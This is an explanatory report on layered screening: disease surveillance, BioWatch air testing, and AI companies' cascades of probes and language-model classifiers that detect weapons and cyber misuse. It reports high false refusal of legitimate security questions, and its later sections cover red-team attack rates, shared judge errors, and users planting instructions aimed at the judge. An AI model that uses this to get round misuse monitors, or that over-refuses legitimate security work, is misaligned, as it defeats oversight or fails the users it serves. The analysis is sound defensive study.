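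Such figures are scarce, according to England's surveillance team, because evaluators need a complete list of real events to calculate them. Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems* that no such list exists for most threats. Laboratories can confirm influenza, but no independent source records every surge in hay fever. Respiratory illness has also risen in some autumns without a matching rise in laboratory reports. Evaluators who count an alarm about such a rise as false may be wrong, so some published predictive values are probably too low. Morbey and colleagues add that most evaluations test only the algorithm, not the people who decide how to respond to its alarms.

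### Two to fourteen days earlier?

The main argument for syndromic surveillance is that it gives officials extra time. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a December 2025 preprint review by Getsova and Rangelova, reports that it gives warning two to fourteen days before laboratory confirmation. The review also reports an average sensitivity of 47 percent and a specificity of 92 percent for emergency-room data. Both claims seem weaker when compared with the studies the review cites.

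The range of two to fourteen days is for pharmacy sales. People may buy rehydration products about two weeks before doctors confirm an outbreak of diarrhoea, but sales of cough and fever medicines lead emergency-room visits by only about 2.8 days. Sales can also be less sensitive than emergency-room counts, and a Japanese study found that tracking prescriptions for influenza added little. The longest lead for emergency rooms in the review's table is eight days, but Getsova and Rangelova also describe a study in which emergency-room visits signalled an influenza A epidemic four weeks before the laboratory benchmark of two consecutive weeks with more than 1 percent of samples positive.

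The sensitivity and specificity are averages over five studies of emergency-room data, by Espino and Wagner, Morbey, Reis and Mandl, Guasticchi and colleagues, and Rosenkötter and colleagues.

| Study | What it examined | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lead over laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espino and Wagner | Codes given to patients with respiratory illness | 44% | 97% | 4 to 7 days |
| Morbey | Seasonal epidemics | 100% for influenza, 0% for adenovirus | not given | up to 7 days |
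| Reis and Mandl | Ways of grouping complaints and diagnoses | 26 to 47% | 93% | not given |
| Guasticchi and colleagues | Definitions of syndromes | 22 to 90% | not given | not given |
| Rosenkötter and colleagues | Influenza in several European countries | 0 to 100% | 57 to 89% | up to 8 days, but sometimes late |

Espino and Wagner's 44 percent is the share of ill patients correctly flagged by their codes, while Morbey's 100 percent is for alarms that detect an epidemic. Averaging the two has no clear meaning. Even averaging Morbey's own results would give 50 percent, which is wrong for both influenza and adenovirus. In the influenza A study with the four-week lead, emergency-room visits had a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 75 percent, far from the review's averages of 47 and 92 percent. Those averages are not a sound basis for predicting how a new system will perform,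 least of all one for chatbot conversations.

Individual studies show that early warning is possible. The 2026 meta-analysis cites research in which monitoring New York ambulance calls detected respiratory outbreaks about 18 days before public health investigators recognised them. An exercise with several American detection systems found a lead of one day. The meta-analysis also mentions a system that collected data successfully every day but missed several nationwide outbreaks.

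Syndromic surveillance can also detect an outbreak before the laboratory does and still be slower than other sources. Laboratory confirmation is slow, so almost any other source is faster. In the New York school outbreak, the fastest source was a doctor who saw dozens of vomiting children and reported them the same day.

### BioSense and the change of purpose

The proposed federal budget for 2005 included over $100 million for BioSense, the CDC's national system. Stoto objected that this sum left out the cost of responding to alarms, which he considered the most important cost. New York's health department estimated that running its own system, including routine follow-up, cost $150,000 a year.

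According to *The Evolution of BioSense*, the programme began as a system centred on the CDC and later concentrated on helping state and local health departments build their own capacity. Its users also moved from alerts about bioterrorism towards situational awareness, or following the effects of an event that officials already know about.

Surveillance is more reliable when analysts already know which area and symptoms to watch, as they do after a flood or during a heatwave. They can then take seriously small changes that would mean little on an ordinary day. The base rate of real outbreaks is also higher at these times, so a larger share of alarms are correct. New York's health department used surveillance this way in its two clearest episodes. In November 2002, after several citywide alarms, it asked doctors to order more tests and to remind patients about hand washing. After the 2003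 blackout, it told the public to throw away perishable food.

Officials have also used surveillance for reassurance. During the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican National Convention of 2004, New York's system showed no unusual citywide rise in people seeking emergency care. When a system that missed all 49 reported outbreaks shows nothing unusual, a small outbreak is still possible, but a very large one is unlikely. Public fear can prevent even this limited reassurance by triggering false alarms. In the Washington area in 2001, only five people were known to have been harmed by anthrax, but so many worried people went to emergency rooms that the surveillance systems raised alarms.

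### BioWatch: confirmed, and still false

All of these systems start with a vague signal, whereas BioWatch starts with a laboratory test and follows it with another. BioWatch is a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme that monitors the air for biological weapons. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes BioWatch's history.

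BioWatch has about 600 collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas that draw air through filters. Workers usually take the filters to a laboratory once a day. Technicians there use PCR, a method of copying DNA, to look for five dangerous agents. They first run one test per agent. If any test is positive, they run several more for that agent, each aimed at a different part of its DNA. The laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result" only if these are positive too. A committee of local health officials and emergency services then decides whether the public is in danger.

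From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch declared 149 of these confirmed results. None came from an attack or indicated a threat to public health.

False positives were rare relative to the number of tests. If 600 collectors each supplied one filter a day for ten years, laboratories examined about 2.2 million filters. On that rough count, one filter in 15,000 gave a confirmed positive, which implies a specificity of about 99.99 percent. The positive predictive value for an attack was still zero, because no attacks occurred.

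Most of the 149 results came from the tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Scientists attribute them to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Before BioWatch, nobody had had a reason to find out how common that relative was. The second round of tests didn't remove the error because, until late 2011, both rounds used tests that the CDC had developed for the same laboratory network, and the relative could test positive on both.

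BioWatch then adopted a stricter limit for counting a sample as positive, began using Department of Defense screening tests and, in December 2012, added tests designed to distinguish dangerous from harmless *Francisella*. It had no more confirmed positives through 2014. GAO did not establish that the changes caused the drop, since the yearly numbers had varied widely before. A stricter limit generally makes a test less sensitive. Nobody knows how sensitive BioWatch is to a real attack, because DHS can't test it by releasing live pathogens in a city. DHS officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they lacked reliable evidence for this.

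A more accurate test for *Francisella tularensis* would solve only part of the problem, because even a perfect one would detect dangerous bacteria that occur naturally. DHS is worried about attacks, and the DNA on a filter can't show whether anyone released it on purpose. A confirmatory test has to check for the threat itself. An AI company that runs a second classifier to check whether a conversation concerns pathogens will correct some mistakes about the subject, but will learn little about whether the user is a student or a terrorist.

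DHS has tried repeatedly to replace BioWatch. In 2021 it planned to combine air sensors with machine learning, but GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that such sensors can register pollen, soil and diesel exhaust as a biological agent. DHS hoped an algorithm would screen out these errors, though nobody had used one for this purpose in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that DHS later paused the project. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice from April 2026, describes the old method of filters and PCR as still in use in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

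### After the alarm

Better algorithms have helped less than their designers hoped. Simulations that Stoto reviewed showed only marginal gains from advanced methods of combining several data sources. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* (Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues, 2008) compared 3,582 algorithmic signals with 4,427 outbreak reports in Germany for norovirus and *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Local health departments had higher sensitivity and a higher positive predictive value than the algorithms, even though the algorithms worked with confirmed cases instead of vague complaints.

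Balter and colleagues wrote that detecting an unusual number of visits was not technically difficult, but finding a quick, sensible and affordable response was. Emergency rooms would not collect extra specimens because the results rarely changed a patient's treatment and the work fell on their own staff. Balter and colleagues thought rapid bedside tests would help a great deal if doctors ordered them. With such a test, the department in New York could have learned within hours what took it more than five weeks to learn.

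Money has tended to go to software instead. Burkom (2017), one of the developers of ESSENCE, observed that surveillance tools were multiplying while tight budgets often kept departments from hiring experts to use them. BioWatch also no longer holds routine large-scale exercises to prepare for a real alarm, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*, which reports on an inspector general's review.

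Stoto proposed that health departments agree in advance on how to respond to each alarm. The first steps would be to check other existing data and then ask doctors to watch for certain cases. An AI company could write a similar plan, and it would have one advantage over New York City, where patients had usually gone home before anyone thought to take a specimen. The company could still read a flagged conversation if it had kept it.

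## How much human work does a second test save?

An AI company can cut the number of conversations people have to read by more than 99 percent if it runs a second automated test on everything the first one flags. The reduction is smaller when both tests make the same mistakes, and the second test also wrongly clears a few harmful conversations.

A second test is needed because the base rate of misuse is low. Axelsson (2000) first set out this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins, and a detector that catches both. If the detector also flags one in 100,000 harmless events, it produces about one false flag a day, and two in three flags are correct. If it flags one in 1,000, it produces 100 false flags a day, and only 2 percent of its flags are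 correct.

Sensitivity affects the share of correct flags much less than the false positive rate does. At the lower false positive rate, 58 percent of flags are still correct even if the detector catches only 70 percent of break-ins. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such systems was their ability to avoid flagging harmless events. Several of the detectors whose test results he collected had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

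It is hard to build a single test that flags only one in 100,000 harmless events. Two tests can reach that rate together if one flags 1 percent of harmless events, the other flags 0.1 percent, their errors are independent, and only events flagged by both count.

### Multiplying the error rates

A cascade is a screen followed by a confirmatory test, as in COVID-19 testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article about tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives HIV testing as the best-known medical example. It notes that an expensive or laborious confirmatory test is acceptable because few people need it.

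Suppose a screen catches 95 percent of harmful conversations, and a confirmatory test catches 90 percent of the harmful ones it receives. Reviewers then see 85.5 percent of harmful conversations (90 percent of 95 percent). If the screen also flags 5 percent of harmless conversations and the confirmatory test flags 0.1 percent of those, reviewers see 0.005 percent of harmless conversations, or one in 20,000.

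combined sensitivity = sensitivity of the screen × sensitivity of the confirmatory test

combined false positive rate = false positive rate of the screen × false positive rate of the confirmatory test

These formulas assume that the two tests' errors are independent, meaning the confirmatory test is no more likely to be wrong about a conversation that the screen got wrong than about any other. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' results depend on each other.

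If two tests err independently, a cascade's sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. When the sensitivities are close to one and the false positive rates are close to zero, adding the second test can remove nearly all the false flags while reducing sensitivity by a tenth.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply the formulas to programs that attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. A simple scorer checks each reply for signs that the attack worked. In their calculation, it catches 90 percent of successful attacks but also marks 30 percent of failed ones as successes, often because a refusal repeats the harmful phrase. If 5 percent of attacks succeed, only 14 percent of the replies it marks as successes are real successes. Adding a judge with a sensitivity of 85 percent and a false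 positive rate of 10 percent raises that share to 57 percent.

### Ten million conversations a day

In an invented example, a company handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are harmful. Its screen and confirmatory test have the error rates above. Each reviewer spends five minutes on a flagged conversation and reads for six hours a day, which comes to 72 conversations a day.

| Method | Flags sent to people | Harmful ones among them | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
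|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 500,090 | 95 | 0.02% | about 6,900 |
| Screen, then confirmatory test | 586 | 85.5 | 15% | about 8 |
| Confirmatory test on every conversation | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | about 140 |
| One strict test | 586 | 60 | 10% | about 8 |

With the screen alone, human review would need a workforce the size of a small town, and each reviewer would find a harmful conversation about once every 73 working days. Adding the confirmatory test would reduce the workforce to eight people, each finding ten or eleven harmful conversations a day.

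The strict test in the last row is a single classifier with its threshold set high enough to produce the same 586 flags. Its sensitivity of 60 percent is an assumption. For the same amount of reading, the cascade finds 25.5 more harmful conversations a day. A good enough single test could match the cascade, but it would have to run on all 10 million conversations, and better tests tend to be more expensive.

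Running the confirmatory test on everything catches 4.5 more harmful conversations a day than the cascade does, but it needs about 140 reviewers. It also takes far more computing. If one run of the confirmatory test takes 50 times as much computing as one run of the screen, the cascade takes about 7 percent as much computing as running the confirmatory test on everything.

### What a cascade loses

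In the example, the screen misses five harmful conversations each day, which no later stage can recover, and the confirmatory test discards another 9.5. Reviewers may dismiss some of the remaining 85.5 by mistake. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that requiring two positive results can never be more sensitive than using one test.

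A company that wants to miss fewer harmful conversations can loosen the screen and rely on the confirmatory test to filter out most of the extra flags. Suppose a lower threshold raises the screen's sensitivity to 99 percent and its false positive rate to 15 percent. The screen now flags 1.5 million conversations a day, but the confirmatory test also flags only about 1,590 of them, 89 of which are harmful. The company needs 22 reviewers instead of 8 and finds 3.6 more harmful conversations a day.

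Cascades can also lose cases by counting an incomplete test as a negative result. Noumi and colleagues found that security-testing software often records an attack as failed when the scorer could not evaluate it, for example because the reply was cut short or the provider blocked it. They expect this to happen more often with attacks that were working. A misuse cascade would make the same error if it dropped every flag on which the confirmatory test crashed. They recommend a separate "unscoreable" result. They also warn that the text under examination may contain instructions addressed to the judge, so a user could try to make the confirmatory test clear a flag.

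These losses are hard to measure. In the example, the confirmatory test discards about 499,500 conversations a day, and only one in 52,600 is harmful. If reviewers read a random thousand of them, they would almost certainly find no harmful ones. The company would have to run known harmful examples through both tests instead, and these may not resemble what real users write.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

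The figure of eight reviewers assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If the confirmatory test wrongly confirms 2 percent of the screen's false flags instead of 0.1 percent, about 10,000 harmless conversations a day go to human review, and the company needs about 140 reviewers.

This is the worst case for a confirmatory test with an overall false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If it ran on all 10 million conversations, the test would flag about 10,000 harmless ones, equal to 2 percent of the screen's false flags. In the worst case, the screen has already flagged all of these, so it saves computing but no human work, and the number of reviewers is the same as in the third row of the table.

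Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for everything between independence and the worst case:

share of harmless conversations that both tests flag = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The two false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the tests' errors. When ρ is zero, the combined false positive rate is the product of the two rates. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two. With rates of 5 percent and 0.1 percent, it reaches that maximum when ρ is only 0.14. Most people would call that a weak correlation, but it produces twenty times as many false flags as zero correlation would.

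| Correlation between errors, as a share of the maximum | False flags sent to people each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 21 |
| 36% | 3,920 | 56 |
| 48% | 5,060 | 71 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 140 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the 36 and 48 percent figures by testing pairs of probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on 15 models. Each probe had to decide whether a statement was true, and the two percentages are averages for two ways of building the probes. The corresponding rows of the table are only a rough guide, because the tests concerned facts rather than misuse and the probes made far more errors than one in a thousand. Still, those rows suggest that a company should plan for dozens of reviewers rather than eight.

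Fanshawe and colleagues found shared errors when patients repeated a stool test for hidden blood, which helps doctors decide whom to examine for bowel cancer. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive. If errors on the repeat test had been independent, about 11 of these 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. The test detects blood whatever its cause, and someone who bleeds for a harmless reason will often still be bleeding when the second sample is taken.

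Shared errors affect sensitivity much less, and in a cascade they slightly improve it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second confirms more of the true cases that the first flagged. In the invented example, depending on how strongly the tests' errors are linked, the cascade finds between 85 and 90 of the 100 harmful conversations, and the number of false flags can be anything from zero to 10,000.

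A company can easily check whether the two tests share false positives. Almost everything the screen flags is harmless, so the fraction of those conversations that the confirmatory test also flags is close to its false positive rate on them. If it flags 2 percent when the developers expected 0.1 percent, they will see the problem on the first day, without anyone labelling a conversation.

### Why two tests on one model fail together

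Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much insulin would kill an adult, and the screen flags the question. The company then runs a confirmatory test on the conversation, using the same language model with longer instructions. Both tests rely on what the model learned from the same text about which words tend to accompany poisoning, so a question that causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause a false alarm in the other. Neither test has the information that the user is a nurse. BioWatch's laboratories had the same problem when a harmless bacterium set off both rounds of their tests.

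Noumi and colleagues describe two differently worded prompts to one model as "one detector with extra latency". They assume that, on some share of the first stage's mistakes, the second-stage judge repeats the same answer. As that share rises to 100 percent, the benefit of the second stage falls to zero.

A second test can repeat the first test's mistakes even when its design is different. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared cheap judges that return only probabilities with language models that reason before they answer. All of them graded work that people had already graded, such as essays and chatbot replies. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev, one of the cheap judges, on 96 percent of the mistakes about which Jev was most confident. Independent errors would have matched about 50 percent of the time.

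Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades that kept the cheap judge's confident verdicts and had a language model decide the rest. On most sets of work, these cascades could match the best language model at less than half its cost. But with the lower-priced language models, they were never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Unlike these cascades, a misuse cascade sends on every flag, however confident the screen is, but both depend equally on the second stage being right where the first is wrong.

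Buying the confirmatory test from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) suggests one reason is that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

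Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe. But the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe it didn't fall at all. After adjusting for the probes' greater accuracy, the researchers also found that probes shared as many of their errors as the models' written answers did. Reading models' internal activity therefore doesn't guarantee that two tests will make independent errors.

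A confirmatory test that uses different evidence would probably help more than one that uses a different model. It could look at the account's earlier conversations, or at what the user did with the answer, neither of which the screen sees. But tests that examine different evidence can also disagree about true cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of COVID-19 antibody tests, which may turn positive weeks after infection, when a PCR test is already negative. A cascade that required both tests to be positive would miss many people who had been infected. Similarly, a check of account history would tend to clear someone who had opened the account that morning to plan an attack.

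### When is a flag worth reading?

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for network security: responding to every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A simple rule for deciding which flags to read is to review a flag if

chance that the flag is correct × value of catching a harmful conversation > cost of the review

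*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives figures for a much milder problem, a language model that drafts replies to customers. It assumes that checking a correct draft costs $0.42 and missing a bad one $50. At those costs, a check is worthwhile if the draft has more than about a 0.8 percent chance of being bad, so a flag would be worth reading even if it were wrong 98 times in 100.

For misuse, suppose each five-minute review costs $5 and reviewers never make mistakes, though real ones do. The two tests divide the 10 million conversations into three groups.

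| Group | Conversations | Harmful ones | Review cost per harmful conversation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag it | 586 | 85.5 | $34 |
| Only the screen flags it | about 499,500 | 9.5 | about $263,000 |
| The screen does not flag it | about 9.5 million | 5 | about $9.5 million |

If the company had people review every conversation the screen flags, it would spend $2.5 million a day and find 95 harmful conversations, at an average of about $26,000 each. That average is misleading, because the cascade would find 85.5 of them for less than $3,000 in total. The rest of the money would go to finding the other 9.5, at about $263,000 each.

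A company can find more harmful conversations at lower cost by loosening either test, and it should normally try both changes before it drops the confirmatory test and has people read everything. Loosening the screen as described above finds 3.6 more harmful conversations a day at about $1,400 each in review costs. If a lower threshold gave the confirmatory test a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the cascade would find 4.75 more a day at about $4,700 each.

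### Which harms justify $263,000

The value of catching a harmful conversation is the damage the company can expect to prevent. That depends on how likely the user is to carry out the plan, how much harm would follow, and whether the company can stop it. Someone who wants help with a phishing email may cost the victims a few thousand dollars, and could write the email without a chatbot. Spending $263,000 to find that person makes no sense, though spending $34 probably does. The same is true of most fraud, spam and small-scale hacking.

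For a planned killing, if preventing one death is worth $10 million, the review pays for itself when finding the conversation has at least a 2.6 percent chance of preventing a death. Many violent remarks to a chatbot would fall below that threshold, but a message that names a victim, a weapon and a date might meet it. For a biological attack that would kill a thousand people, a one in 38,000 chance of preventing the attack would be enough. Review could also be worth its cost for an attack on a hospital's computers or a power grid.

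The harms that would justify this price are also the rarest, and the price rises as the harm becomes rarer. If only one of the 10 million conversations concerned a biological weapon, the company would spend about $26 million on review for each extra case it found. Reviewing every conversation that a broad screen flags is therefore a poor way to look for the most serious harms.

A narrow screen could bring the cost per extra case back down. Suppose the company builds one for biological weapons alone, which still catches 95 percent of harmful conversations but flags only 0.05 percent of harmless ones. It would produce about 5,000 flags a day, which would take 69 reviewers to read and cost $25,000 a day. Reading every flagged conversation, instead of running the confirmatory test first, would catch one extra case about every ten days, again at about $263,000 each. For a weapon that could kill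 thousands of people, that is worth paying if even a small fraction of those users could have carried out an attack. Reviewers would also read almost 5,000 harmless conversations every day, many of them presumably from biology students, doctors and novelists.

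## How do AI companies screen conversations in stages?

AI companies usually screen conversations with a cascade of two automated tests. They automate both because they aim to stop a dangerous answer while the chatbot is still writing it, and no person could read the conversation in time.

One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cascade that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written policy from which the company generates training examples for its classifiers.

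### Anthropic's cascade, step by step

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. Some harms are detectable only when the two are read together, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the message first and then keeps checking the answer as Claude writes it. The new classifier let fewer attacks through but took 50% more compute to run.

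They then split the work into two stages to bring the cost down:

1. A small language model checks every exchange.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the conversation carries on. About 90 percent of traffic goes no further.
3. The other 10 percent goes to a larger language model, which costs about three times as much per exchange.
4. If the larger model flags the exchange too, the system blocks the answer.

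The first stage can flag many harmless requests because a flag only triggers a second check, which the user needn't notice. If Claude refused every request the first stage flagged, it would turn down one in ten. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. They set the second threshold much higher, so that the larger second-stage model, working alone, would flag 0.1 percent of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.

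The first stage uses most of the compute. If the small model uses one unit per exchange and the large one uses three, then for 100 exchanges the small model uses 100 units, and the large model, which processes only ten of them, uses 30. The first stage therefore uses 100 of the 130 units, or 77 percent, the figure the paper reports. Reducing the compute used in the first stage therefore saves more than sending fewer exchanges to the second.

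The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Splitting the work into stages contributed a factor of roughly two. The rest came from a newer model and more efficient software, which by themselves cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three.

The production version replaces the small language model with a probe, a classifier based on a model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a language model. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the cascade of two language models.

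| System | Cost of screening (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious attack, for the last column, is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

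### How often does it refuse harmless requests?

The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month of real traffic (December 2025 to January 2026) that the cascade scored in the background. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent, and the specificity is at least about 99.95 percent.

Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first version of these classifiers reported a refusal rate of 0.38 percent, almost eight times as high. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of that earlier design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from something other than the cascade.

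Adding a first stage saved a great deal of computing but may hardly have reduced false refusals. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent of traffic. The cascade of two language models, whose second stage had the same setting of 0.1 percent on WildChat, refused 0.036 percent. If the two stages had made independent errors, a first stage that passed on only a tenth of harmless traffic would have cut false refusals by about nine-tenths. The comparison is loose because the two systems used different models and some of the refusals were correct, but one would expect this pattern from two language models that learned from the same kind of examples.

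### How a probe works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. The activations carry whatever the model has worked out so far about the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

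The h's are the activations, and the developers find the w's and b by training on labelled examples. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The model already computes the activations to answer, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the model they guarded.

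A probe has to score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A dangerous answer may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. Anthropic's version gives the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful, so a harmless opening has little effect. It also averages the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token doesn't trigger a flag. The probe missed the most attacks with neither adjustment and the fewest with both.

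A text classifier is a separate model that interprets the words itself, while a probe uses the activations Claude produces as it interprets a request in order to answer it. If Claude understands the request well enough to answer, its activations probably contain evidence of what the request is about, even when a smaller classifier has misunderstood it. That would explain why probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, though Cunningham and colleagues measured only the difference, not its cause. They ranked recorded attacks by the suspicion score each classifier gave them. The rankings from a probe and a text classifier agreed less than the rankings from two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of a probe and a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

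These tests used attacks, so they show that probes and text classifiers miss different attacks, but they provide little evidence about false positives. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, and the production system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade of two language models.

The production system also differs from a simple cascade, in which both tests must be positive. Its final score is a weighted average, with 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the language model. A very high probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the language model's score alone would not, and formulas that multiply the two tests' error rates do not describe the system exactly.

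### How many attacks get through?

Anthropic paid people to attack the production system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious attack, which did not produce detailed answers to all eight questions.

One successful attack is too few to establish that the production system is the strongest of the four. The true rate could be as high as 28 per million attempts (the upper limit of the 95 percent interval), more than the earlier system's 18.7. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked against the cascade of two language models across the test questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

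No one can convert these rates into a sensitivity either. Many attempts fail because Claude itself refuses or gives a useless answer, so the classifiers didn't stop all of them. The share of real users' harmful exchanges that the system catches is unknown.

### Google's two thresholds

Google DeepMind tested a different kind of cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave their probe two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts in between.

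Anthropic's first stage can clear an exchange but can't block one on its own. Google's can do both, so a harmless prompt that its probe scores as almost certainly harmful is blocked without a second check. This arrangement makes sense if the probe is rarely wrong when its scores are very high or very low. A second check would also correct fewer of these errors than one might expect, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models usually repeated a cheap judge's most confident mistakes.

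Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap language model, gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade of the two could do better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide and overlapped for most of the settings they compared, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

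Their probe had to work on very long prompts, since programmers often paste in whole collections of code. A probe that averaged its score over the entire prompt missed 99 percent of the harmful requests in such prompts, because a short request barely changes the average. The probe they chose goes by the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens and missed 3 percent.

The work informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini. The probes in the study read only the user's prompt, so they would have to detect a harmful request before Gemini had written anything.

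### Why cyber misuse looks like defence

A security engineer protecting a company's computers looks for the same weaknesses a criminal would, often with the same tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, sort cybersecurity activities into three kinds: those that are harmless regardless of who does them, such as writing a patch for a flaw; those that are harmful regardless of who does them, such as stealing passwords; and those that are harmful only when the purpose is malicious, such as scanning a network or testing whether a system can be broken into.

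The purpose of a request often depends on facts outside the conversation, which a classifier has no access to. For example, someone might ask an AI agent to scan a company's servers for weak points. This is routine work if the company hired them to do it, but otherwise it may be the first step in an attack.

Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on several kinds of harmless and harmful text to measure how much this matters. Security experts wrote or selected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous break-in happened or whether a piece of code has a flaw.

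| Test material | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised harmful requests missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

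The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary coding prompt, and Flash was almost 50 times as likely. A single specificity figure for either classifier would hide this difference. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1 percent while its filter flagged one in 15, or one in seven, of security professionals' questions.

Kramár and colleagues accepted that outcome deliberately. When they chose the probe's threshold, they counted a false flag on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false flag on a harmless security question. There is so much ordinary traffic that even a small error rate would interrupt many people. With this weighting, security workers, who have the most legitimate use for the tool, see the most refusals.

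### Reflection AI's cyber probe

Screening is harder still when the AI works as an agent, because one session may include hundreds of messages and actions, most of them harmless. To locate the harm within a session, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe for the company's model Beam. They divided recorded sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so its score at each token reflects what came before.

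Alfano and colleagues compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read each chunk together with the text before it. Each monitor's threshold let it flag at most 5 percent of the harmless sessions in a separate dataset. They then repeated the comparison with a limit of 1 percent. The table shows the results on test sessions, where the share of harmless sessions flagged differed slightly from these limits.

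| | Probe, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Probe, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
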